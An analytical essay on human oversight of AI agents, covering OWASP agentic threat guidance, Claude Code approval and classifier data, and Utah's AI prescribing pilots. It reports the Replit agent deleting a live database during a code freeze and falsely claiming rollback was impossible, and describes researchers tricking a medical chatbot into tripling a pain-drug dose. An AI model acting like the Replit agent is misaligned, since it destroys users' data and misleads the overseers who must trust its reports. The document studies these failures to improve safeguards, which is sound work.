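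OWASP's *Agentic AI* (2025), version 1.1 of a guide to threats and mitigations, lists this kind of spread as threat T5, cascading hallucinations. A single agent can reinforce its own error when it reviews its earlier work or recalls something from memory, and when several agents work together, one passes the error to the next. All four of OWASP's scenarios for T5 start with an attacker planting a falsehood, but the jacket refund needs no attacker. Sotiropoulos (2026) gives another example without an attacker in *Agentic Security*. An agent mistakes ordinary network traffic for an attack, other agents accept the alert, and together they shut down systems that nobody was attacking.

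For T5, OWASP recommends a second validation before AI-generated knowledge is used in critical decisions. It also recommends that agents record the source of each item in memory and that organisations be able to restore an earlier version. OWASP acknowledges that the second validation will face the same scaling limits as human oversight. Using more agents as validators avoids the shortage of human reviewers, but agents built on similar models may make the same error, as when all five coding models generated the same 104 nonexistent package names.

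### The Replit deletion

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for software companies, was building an app with an AI agent from the company Replit. He described what he wanted and the agent wrote the code, an approach known as vibe coding. SaaStr's *Replit's new release address most of the challenges we hit vibe coding* gives Lemkin's account. After nine days and more than 100 hours of work, he had ordered a code freeze, meaning the agent should change nothing, and had warned it eleven times in capital letters. The agent ran database queries that came back empty, then issued commands that deleted the live database, which held 1,206 records of executives and at least 1,196 company profiles.

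The agent then told Lemkin that a rollback was impossible and that it had destroyed every version of the database, according to a post of his reproduced in LatestLY's *Replit AI Goes Rogue*. He tried the rollback anyway and it worked. The Stack's *Vibe coding CEO deletes production database* points out that Replit's quick-start guide already said a rollback covered database changes. According to SaaStr, the agent had no access to Replit's internal documentation on backups, so it had no good source for its claims about them.

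Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, acknowledged that the agent had deleted production data and called this "unacceptable". The company began separating development databases from live ones that weekend. It also promised a mode in which the agent could plan without changing anything. NDTV quotes Masad offering a refund and a postmortem.

Both sides therefore agree that the deletion happened, but what led up to it is less certain. The Stack notes that Lemkin did not publish his exact prompts or the whole sequence of events, and doubts that a quickly built test project should be called "production". The agent's explanation that it had "panicked" is weak evidence, because a model generates accounts of its past actions in the same way as any other text, and this one had just been wrong about the rollback.

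Later security guidance describes the incident less accurately. According to OWASP's guide, the agent invented a fake database, deleted the real one and produced false test results. The guide lists the case under supply chain attacks. Sotiropoulos lists it under rogue agents and says the agent invented a maintenance task and deleted Replit's own production database, but the database was SaaStr's. He also quotes Replit's chief executive, Masad, as saying that the agent "hid it and lied about it". Those words do not appear in Masad's statement as quoted by The Stack, though Lemkin did accuse the agent of lying.

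Lemkin had required his approval for every change, but only by saying so in the conversation. No software enforced the rule, so the agent could act without his approval. SaaStr says that a true freeze was impossible on Replit at the time. Lemkin was also the only check on the false statement about the rollback, and at first he believed it. He told Fortune (*AI coding tool Replit wiped database called it a catastrophic failure*, 2025) that the same things would have happened even if he had known what he knew now, but he would have challenged the agent's report.

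### OWASP's advice for the people who approve

Threat T10 in OWASP's guide (overwhelming the human in the loop) covers reviewers who receive more agent requests than they can consider and start rushing their approvals. An attacker can also overload reviewers deliberately so that they approve a harmful request along with the harmless ones.

Playbook 5 is OWASP's main set of remedies. In it, OWASP tells organisations to rank the review queue by risk, using an AI trust score, and to approve low-risk requests automatically. They should cap the number of notifications and requests, shift work between reviewers so that no one tires, and give reviewers short AI-assisted explanations to help them decide faster. Organisations should also log each time a person overrules the agent, and flag high-risk requests that someone first denied and later approved in suspicious circumstances. OWASP does not say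 how many requests a person can handle in an hour, and it reports no test of these measures.

OWASP (2025) published a separate Top 10 for Agentic Applications in the same month as version 1.1 of the guide, with input from more than 100 contributors. Its ninth entry, ASI09, is Human-Agent Trust Exploitation, in which people trust an agent's output too much and approve something harmful. In Sotiropoulos's example, a false entry in an assistant's memory influences the verification of a supplier payment. The assistant tells a finance employee that the payment is safe because "policy requirements were verified", and the employee approves it, although it is fraudulent.

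Velida, in *Preventing Human-Agent Trust Exploitation in AI Agents*, quotes the entry's guidelines while applying them to a home-built chatbot for health data. One calls for a plain-language summary of the risk, "not model-generated rationales". Velida interprets this as meaning that developers should write the summary, because a model might rationalise its own mistakes. Playbook 5 recommends nearly the opposite. The two documents may be meant for different readers, since ASI09 refers here to systems that interact with users and Playbook 5 refers to professional reviewers. However, the finance employee in Sotiropoulos's example is both a user and a professional reviewer.

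Velida also notes that if the chatbot answers a question about someone's data without having called any of its data tools, it has probably made the answer up. Software can easily detect the missing call from the log, without relying on anyone's judgement. The same test would catch a support agent that stated a delivery date without looking up the order.

### What users of coding agents approve

Some of the best data on approvals come from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. In its original default mode, it asks the user before it runs a command or changes a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93 per cent of these prompts, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives a figure of 97 per cent.

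As with overridden drug warnings, the approval rate alone doesn't prove carelessness, because most commands are safe. Suppose one prompt in 1,000 is for a dangerous command, and users reject 3 per cent of the harmless ones because they want something done differently. A user who catches every dangerous command will approve 96.9 per cent of prompts, while one who catches only 13.6 per cent of the dangerous commands will approve 97.0 per cent.

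Users reject far more when the agent presents a plan for a whole task. They turn down 39 per cent of these plans, which suggests that they read a proposal when they care about its subject. But they may reject a plan because they dislike its design, so this figure doesn't show that they would notice a dangerous step.

To measure detection directly, Anthropic had a research vendor run an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. The testers worked on coding tasks in a test environment, and once in each session the vendor replaced the text of a permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what for. Only 143 of them, or 13.6 per cent, refused the command. Physicians caught planted errors in drafted replies to patients at about twice that rate.

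Anthropic gave the same commands to a classifier, a model that decides whether to allow each action, and it blocked 937 of the 1,053, or 89 per cent. Of the 116 commands the classifier missed, the testers refused only six, or about 5 per cent. Adding human approval to the classifier would therefore have raised the share blocked from 89.0 to 89.6 per cent. Six is a small number, but the result fits the suspicion that people also have trouble seeing what an automatic check misses.

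The testers refused about 17 per cent of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue may explain the drop, but the people who got through that many prompts may also have been quicker to click from the start. Anthropic does not say whether it timed the dangerous command at random.

Anthropic sells Claude Code and has a commercial interest in fewer interruptions. The testers had no code of their own to lose, and a developer might check a command more carefully if it could wipe a year's work. Figures from real use also favour the classifier but are harder to interpret. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety software had flagged, 6.3 per cent of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 per cent of those with the classifier. A model graded the sessions, and people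 who choose manual approval may work on different tasks.

On August 14, 2026, Anthropic made the classifier the default for new sessions on its individual and team subscriptions, unless the user had already chosen another setting. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent usually looks for a safer way to proceed or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code returns to manual approval, so people get prompts when something may be wrong.

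Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. This advice is hard to reconcile with a detection rate of 13.6 per cent, unless people do much better when reviewing a few important actions than when clicking through dozens of routine ones. The rejection rate for plans gives some support to this idea, but the experiment didn't test it.

### What the classifier cannot judge

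The classifier mainly judges whether the user authorised an action, rather than whether the agent's reasons are true. It receives the user's messages and the commands the agent wants to run. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that the agent can't talk the classifier into a bad decision, and removes tool results because they may contain an attacker's instructions.

This makes misinformation harder to catch. If an agent cancels a computing job that the user never named, the classifier can't tell whether the agent looked up the job's number or made it up. It might still stop the cancellation as unauthorised. But if a shop had authorised its agent to pay refunds within the return window, the classifier couldn't see that the jacket being refunded had arrived 45 days ago.

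In an earlier test, Anthropic's classifier missed 17 per cent of 52 real cases where an agent went beyond what the user wanted. With so few cases, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 9 to 30 per cent. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but treated something the user said as consent. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up" a proposed code change has not agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. On 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic's employees, the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4 per cent, which is low enough that developers have little reason to switch it off.

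### Testing Playbook 5

The jacket refund shows how ranking by risk can fail. The amount is small and the stated reason is valid, so a risk score would probably put the request near the bottom. If the organisation also approves low-risk requests automatically, nobody will read it. Every serious error that the score rates as low-risk reduces triage recall, just as a keyword filter's misses do. A trust score built on the agent's past approvals would be worse, because careless approvals would raise the score and reviewers would then see fewer requests.

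T10 also recommends adjusting oversight to the agent's confidence, among other things. But a confident model is most likely to get a false 60-day policy past the filter. The score should draw on facts the agent didn't supply, such as the amount paid, the customer's earlier refunds and whether anyone can reverse the action.

Automatic approval also conflicts with Playbook 3 of the same guide, which calls for explicit user approval whenever an agent uses a tool for a financial, medical or administrative function. A $5 refund is financial, but most people would call it low-risk, and OWASP does not say which playbook applies. The word "user" is also awkward here, because the user of a shop's support agent is the customer, who has an obvious reason to approve the refund.

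A cap on notifications raises the same problem as a full review queue, because the software has to either hold the requests above the cap or let them through unread. OWASP does not say which it should do, although the choice determines whether the cap makes the application safer.

Spreading the work evenly has a clearer benefit, but Anthropic's figures suggest that it is limited. Even if fatigue caused the entire drop from 17 to 5 per cent, a team that divided its prompts so well that nobody tired would still have missed about five in six dangerous commands.

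The summaries are the weakest part of the playbook. A model that has misread the policy will write that the jacket is within the 60-day window, and the clearer its explanation, the faster the employee will agree. Anthropic found something similar when it used a classifier as the reviewer. The classifier got worse at catching actions that went too far when it saw the agent's messages and tool results as well as the commands. Anthropic suspects that the agent's framing influenced the decision, although the longer transcript may also have contributed. People may respond differently, but the results for the doctors who saw a model's wrong diagnosis before making their own give little reason to expect people to do better.

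A safer approval screen would take its facts from the systems that hold them:

- delivered 45 days ago, according to the order system
- returns accepted for 30 days, with a link to the policy
- refund of $180 to the original card

The agent's reason can appear underneath, labelled as unverified. An employee could reject this refund in a few seconds. But once software has fetched both numbers, it can also compare them, so the shop doesn't need the employee for this decision.

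### Limits that need no reviewer

Microsoft observes that an agent can be "working as designed" and still take steps that people would be unlikely to approve, because its permissions are too broad. Restricting those permissions prevents some of these steps without the need for human approval. The next table applies both restricted permissions and human approval to the refund and to Lemkin's database.

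| Control | The $180 refund | The Replit deletion | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person approves each action | Stops it if the screen shows the delivery date | Stops it if software enforces the approval and the person reads the command | Whatever the person misses |
| Narrow permissions | Limit the total loss | Stop it, because the agent can't reach live data | Wrong actions within the permissions |
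| Reversible actions | Help until the money leaves | Restored the data | Effects outside the system |
| Reading the true state first | Stops it | Could have stopped it, since a count would have found the records | Errors in the source itself |

Human approval is meant to catch more of the agent's errors, while narrow permissions reduce the harm from errors that nobody catches. If the shop's refund tool pays no more than $200 at a time and $2,000 a day, the false 60-day policy can cost the shop at most 11 jacket refunds, or $1,980, a day. The limit also blocks some customers who are owed a refund, so someone at the shop needs to look into why the agent reached it.

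Replit's equivalent is the separation of databases it introduced after the deletion. *Development and production*, part of Replit's current documentation, describes a production database for each published app that is separate from the one used during building. Velida's chatbot is limited even more tightly, because all 12 of its tools can only read data. The worst it can do is tell the user something false, but with health data that is still a serious risk, and permission settings can't remove it.

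A rollback restored Lemkin's data, although the agent had ruled this out and Lemkin, for a while, also believed it was impossible. Neon, which supplies the database technology behind Replit's version history, explains that a rollback restores code and data together, and that the user can first preview the result without changing the live database. But a rollback discards every change since the saved point. If an agent damaged a busy shop's database at noon and the last save was at nine, undoing the damage would also erase three hours of real orders. A rollback also can't recall an email or get money back from a customer. An agent can instead delay such actions for an hour or a day, but this helps only if a person or program checks them in the meantime.

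Having the tool read the true state directly addresses the agent's false belief. The tool should do this at the moment it acts, because another agent may have refunded the same order a minute earlier. The check also has to be part of the tool so that the agent can't skip it. If the shop only instructs the agent to look up the delivery date first, it is relying on the kind of rule that failed Lemkin. The source can also be wrong. If a courier leaves a parcel at the wrong house but records it as delivered, the software will refuse a refund to a customer who is telling the truth.

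Limits also need upkeep, because people loosen them to save time. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, 49.5 per cent of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written rules that let some commands run without a prompt. About 5 per cent allowed any command, and another 43 per cent had rules broad enough to have nearly the same effect. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. Anthropic now sets aside the broadest of these rules while the classifier is in use. An organisation can go further by keeping the limits where the people who work with the agent can't change them.

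With such limits in place, far fewer decisions need a person. If the shop gets 400 refund requests a day and each takes six minutes to approve, approving all of them would take 40 hours. If the refund tool can settle 370 from the delivery date and the policy, the other 30 take three hours. Many of those 30 customers will be disputing the delivery record, so the employee who decides needs the courier's photograph of the doorstep more than a summary from the agent.

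## Utah's step-by-step reduction of physician review

Utah is testing AI systems that prescribe medicine, with less physician review at each stage. Physicians approve every prescription at first, then check prescriptions after the system has issued them, and finally read only a sample. Each reduction is supposed to depend on how well the system performed in the previous stage.

The state runs these pilots through its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which the legislature created in 2024. If the agency that regulates a field agrees, the office can waive particular state rules for one company for up to 12 months and then extend the waiver. The office does not endorse the products.

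### Three pilots

Nolla Health's app issues new prescriptions for acne to adults in Utah. Prices start at $4.99 a month, according to *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026). The software uses photographs of the patient's face and structured clinical data to choose from a list of approved creams and gels. *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (ASCO AI in Oncology, 2026) describes three stages of physician review. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients. In the next stage, which covers 500 patients, the system issues prescriptions itself and a physician reviews them daily. After that, physicians check a sample every week. The pilot ends on October 5, 2027.

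The state describes the stages differently. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, two independent physicians must approve each prescription in the first stage. A company can move on only if physicians agree with the system at least 95 per cent of the time over hundreds of cases and the system misses no "hard stops", the rules that make it hand a case to a person. Review then becomes weekly, and is later replaced by a monthly audit of at least 10 per cent of prescriptions. The office is describing this type of pilot in general, so Nolla may have agreed to shorter intervals. The interval matters to patients because an error could go unreviewed for a month instead of a week.

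An earlier pilot, by the company Doctronic, covers only renewals. Its system went live in December 2025. It can renew about 190 drugs for chronic conditions for 30, 60 or 90 days if a clinician has already prescribed them, but it can't change a dose. A third company, Legion Health, renews psychiatric drugs such as antidepressants. Its thresholds are the most exact, and the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy sets them out in a briefing.

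| | Doctronic | Legion Health | Nolla Health (press account) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the AI may do | Renew about 190 drugs | Renew psychiatric drugs | Start acne creams and gels |
| Physician approves beforehand | 250 prescriptions in each medication group | First 250 requests, with over 98% agreement | First 100 patients |
| Physician reviews afterwards | Soon after each renewal | Next 1,000 requests, with over 99% agreement | 500 patients |
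| Then | Random sample | Monthly random sample | Weekly sample |

Doctronic's threshold used to be 250 prescriptions in total. That averages little more than one prescription for each of the 190 drugs, so the system could have started renewing some drugs on its own before a physician had reviewed any of its renewals for them. The threshold is now counted by medication group, which is a big improvement, though a rarely used drug could still qualify based on reviews of the common drugs in its group.

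### The first five months of renewals

Doctronic's system recommended renewal in 72 per cent of cases, and the reviewing physicians agreed with 91 per cent of those recommendations, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. The system referred the other 28 per cent to a physician, for reasons such as the need for new laboratory tests, according to TechTarget. Physicians considered 31 per cent of those referrals too cautious, according to a comment reposted by Human Progress. Out of 100 requests, then, the system recommended six or seven renewals that a reviewer would have refused, and referred to a physician eight or nine that could have gone ahead.

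The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious safety incidents in an update about three months into the pilot. Doctronic rated the risk in the disagreements from "no risk" to "minor-to-moderate". The sample was small and Doctronic's own physicians reviewed it, but the state has since started an independent evaluation.

The same comment also gives a higher figure of 97 per cent, the share of recommended renewals that at least one of two physicians agreed with. If every case had two reviews and the 91 per cent is an average across them, both physicians rejected 3 per cent of the recommendations and they split on 12 per cent, so they agreed with each other 88 per cent of the time. That fits the State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the state's Medical Licensing Board, which reports that reviewers agree with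 the AI as often as they agree with each other.

The physicians' 88 per cent agreement is a weak standard, however, because two physicians who each approve 91 per cent of renewals would agree about 84 per cent of the time by chance. Kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, is therefore only about 0.27. On these figures, the physicians often disagreed about which renewals were wrong.

### Approval beforehand and review afterwards

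A physician can prevent harm by rejecting a prescription before it reaches the pharmacy, but by the next day can only phone the patient, cancel the remaining refills and ask the company to fix the fault. The formula for errors that get through therefore counts an error caught late as missed. The pharmacist is the last person who can stop a renewal, and may refer any renewal to a physician at the company.

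The risk of delayed physician review depends on the drug. Using the wrong acne cream for a day may cause sore skin, but taking the wrong dose of a heart drug for a day could be fatal. Delayed review is therefore reasonable for mistakes that a physician can still correct the following week.

Later review protects other patients when the system makes the same mistake repeatedly. Suppose it issues 2,000 prescriptions a month and a faulty rule causes errors in 5 per cent of them. A random 10 per cent sample would contain about ten of the errors, and even an inattentive reviewer should notice some. But if only two of the 2,000 contain a serious error, the sample has a 19 per cent chance of including at least one. If the reviewer catches half of the errors they see, the chance of finding at least one falls to about 10 per cent. Sampling can show that a system has got much worse, but it will usually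 miss a rare and dangerous error.

The state also relies on reports from outside the sample. Companies must report a severe adverse event within 24 hours, and the system then returns to full physician review. The rule is sensible, but it works only if someone connects the harm with the prescription. For example, a patient whose acne doesn't improve may stop using the cream without telling anyone.

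### What a clean record can show

Suppose physicians review n prescriptions and find no serious errors. If the true rate of serious errors is p and the cases are independent, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives the highest rate that would still produce a clean record one time in twenty:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

The 95 per cent upper bound on the error rate is 3 per cent after 100 clean reviews and 0.6 per cent after 500. If Nolla's second stage covers 500 patients on top of the first 100, the bound is 0.5 per cent.

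The calculation assumes that the reviewer catches every error. If the reviewer catches only a fraction d of errors, the reviews bound p × d rather than p, and the bound on p becomes 3/(n × d). Physicians caught a quarter to a third of the errors that researchers planted in drafted replies, so the last bound in the table is plausible.

| Clean reviews | Bound if d = 1 | Bound if d = 0.5 | Bound if d = 0.25 | Chance of a clean record if 1 case in 1,000 has a serious error (d = 1) |
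|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 6% | 12% | 90% |
| 250 | 1.2% | 2.4% | 4.8% | 78% |
| 500 | 0.6% | 1.2% | 2.4% | 61% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 0.6% | 1.2% | 37% |

A system that makes a serious error in one of every 1,000 cases would probably pass 500 reviews with no errors found, even if reviewers caught every error. If they caught only half, it would pass 78 per cent of the time. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below one in 1,000, the state would need about 3,000 reviews with no errors found if reviewers catch every error, or 6,000 if they catch half.

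Having two physicians approve each prescription, as the state describes, would help. If each catches half the errors independently, together they catch 75 per cent, and the upper bound on the error rate after 100 cases is 4 per cent instead of 6.

The state's thresholds measure agreement, though, and they allow some disagreements. Legion could have four disagreements in its first 250 cases and still be above 98 per cent. If all four were real errors, the upper bound on the error rate would be about 3.6 per cent. At 95 per cent agreement, a company could have 25 disagreements in 500 cases. The percentage doesn't distinguish a physician who preferred a different cream from one who saw that the patient was pregnant. Requiring zero missed hard stops covers the second case, but only if someone notices the miss.

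### Updates, new patients and misuse

The bound applies only to the system that physicians reviewed and to patients like the ones they saw. If a company replaces the underlying model after 500 clean cases, none of those cases tested the new model. Rerunning the stored cases through the new version would partly fix this and take little physician time, since software can compare the two sets of prescriptions and send a physician only the ones that differ. But the new model may fail on cases unlike the stored ones, so a period of full review after each major update would be safer.

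The mix of patients can also change, since the first people to sign up for an AI prescribing service may be younger, healthier or better at describing their symptoms than those who come later. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) lists unknown self-selection among users as one reason nobody can yet be confident about the safety of AI renewals. Repeat prescriptions for one patient also aren't independent cases, so fifty patients with ten renewals each provide much less evidence than 500 different patients.

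Reviewing ordinary cases also reveals little about how the system responds to people who try to trick it. Axios' *Utah medical licensing board urges state to suspend AI prescriptions* (2026) reports that security researchers got Doctronic's technology to triple a dose of pain medication and recommend methamphetamine as a treatment. They used the company's public chatbot, and the Utah pilot has some separate safeguards, including a ban on controlled substances. That ban protects patients from the methamphetamine advice, which clean reviews could not do.

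### Limiting harm with a drug list

Nolla's system can prescribe only treatments such as topical tretinoin, clindamycin and azelaic acid. It can't order any oral drug, including isotretinoin, an acne medicine that can cause severe birth defects. Software also blocks or refers patients who are under 18, pregnant or breastfeeding, or who have severe acne. Like a cap on the refunds a shop's agent can issue, these limits reduce the harm the worst possible prescription could do. They apply before any physician looks at a prescription, so they don't depend on reviewers staying alert.

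A short list can't limit the harm from what the system overlooks. If it mistakes another skin disease for acne, the cream may be harmless, but the patient goes without the right treatment. The pregnancy rule also depends on the patient knowing and giving the right answer.

Doctronic's much longer list is harder to defend on these grounds. It excludes controlled substances, injectables and drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. But it originally included flecainide, a heart rhythm drug that can be dangerous in the wrong patient, and the state removed the drug only after members of Utah's medical and pharmacy boards raised concerns. In its memo, the AI office also proposed requiring current laboratory results before the system renews certain blood thinners, which seems inconsistent with the list's stated exclusion of drugs that need such tests.

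In all its pilots, the office is less willing to test a use when a wrong answer would do more harm or be harder to undo. This is a good rule, and the number of reviews should follow it too, but Doctronic's threshold is 250 for every medication group. If the state could accept one wrong acne cream in 100 but only one dangerous blood-thinner renewal in 10,000, it would need 300 clean reviews for the cream and 30,000 for the blood thinner, assuming the reviewers make no mistakes.

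### The case for less review

Physician review costs money and makes patients wait. According to the memo, 22.1 per cent of adults in Utah had no primary care provider, and a new patient there may wait weeks or months for an appointment. Going without medicine is also dangerous, and the memo cites an estimate that links 125,000 deaths a year in the United States to patients not taking their medication as prescribed. If an AI system renews a blood pressure drug in minutes for someone who would otherwise run out, that benefit should be weighed against its errors.

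Another reason to reduce physician review is that reviewers have limited attention. A physician who approves hundreds of sound acne prescriptions in a row is likely to miss the bad one, as people do when targets are rare, and could spend that time on the cases the system refers. This supports cutting routine reviews that find nothing, but only if the company gives physicians more time for the difficult cases.

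The office also argues that ordinary renewals are less careful than people assume. In many practices, a covering clinician works through a queue of requests without looking closely at recent tests, and most states let pharmacists supply some emergency refills based on dispensing records alone. But the office concedes that this comparison has limits, because a pharmacist may know the patient and missing information matters most in chronic disease.

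### Objections from physicians

In April, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the Doctronic pilot immediately. It argued that every refill requires a clinical reassessment, without which patients may stay on outdated or poorly chosen treatment for months or years. It also objected that it had learned of the agreement only after the system was live. The state refused the next day. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), officials replied that medical professionals had vetted the pilot beforehand and that a physician was still reviewing every renewal.

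That answers the worry about immediate danger, but the pilot is designed to remove the safeguard it relies on. The board's objection is strongest for the later phases, when the system will renew drugs without anyone asking whether the patient still needs them. The state replies that the software itself must ask about side effects, interactions and whether the drug still works, and that patients must see a clinician at regular intervals. The American College of Physicians (2026) has also urged the board to press for strong safeguards and continued physician oversight.

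Accountability is less clear than the state suggests. Under the Doctronic contract, Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), the licensing division agrees not to enforce several conduct rules against a physician who relies on the AI, is involved only as the named prescriber, and has no direct contact with the patient. Yet the state's FAQ describes the licensing standards for the responsible physicians as "untouched". Patients can still sue. Doctronic's terms of service had tried to rule out malpractice claims, and the AI office proposed removing that clause. Nolla's contract, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), forbids such disclaimers.

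Sara Gerke, a law professor, told ASCO AI in Oncology that Utah can waive its own rules but not federal ones. She said it is unclear whether Nolla's system is a medical device that needs approval from the US Food and Drug Administration.

### Data that would settle the dispute

Doctronic must report each month how many renewals its system accepted and denied, how often physicians agreed, and any complaints or adverse outcomes it learns of. None of these figures measures how many errors the physicians miss. The company could measure this by planting known errors among the cases they review. The state could then use the detection rate and the number of reviews that found no errors to calculate an upper bound on the system's error rate. It would need the counts for each medication group and model version, along with the severity of every disagreement.

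Whether the board or the AI office is right depends mainly on how good ordinary renewals are. To test this, independent physicians could judge renewals from the AI and from covering clinicians without knowing which were which. If they rejected about 9 per cent of both, the board would have a weaker case against the AI and a stronger one against the way clinics handle refills. If they rejected a far smaller share of the clinicians' renewals, the state would have good reason to keep physicians in charge of approval.

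Comparing actual harm would take many more patients. If one in 1,000 patients suffered serious harm after an ordinary renewal and two in 1,000 after an AI renewal, a trial would need about 23,500 patients in each group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. A one-year pilot is unlikely to include that many. The state will probably have to base its decision on prescribing errors rather than injuries, so it matters more that the people counting the errors don't work for the company.
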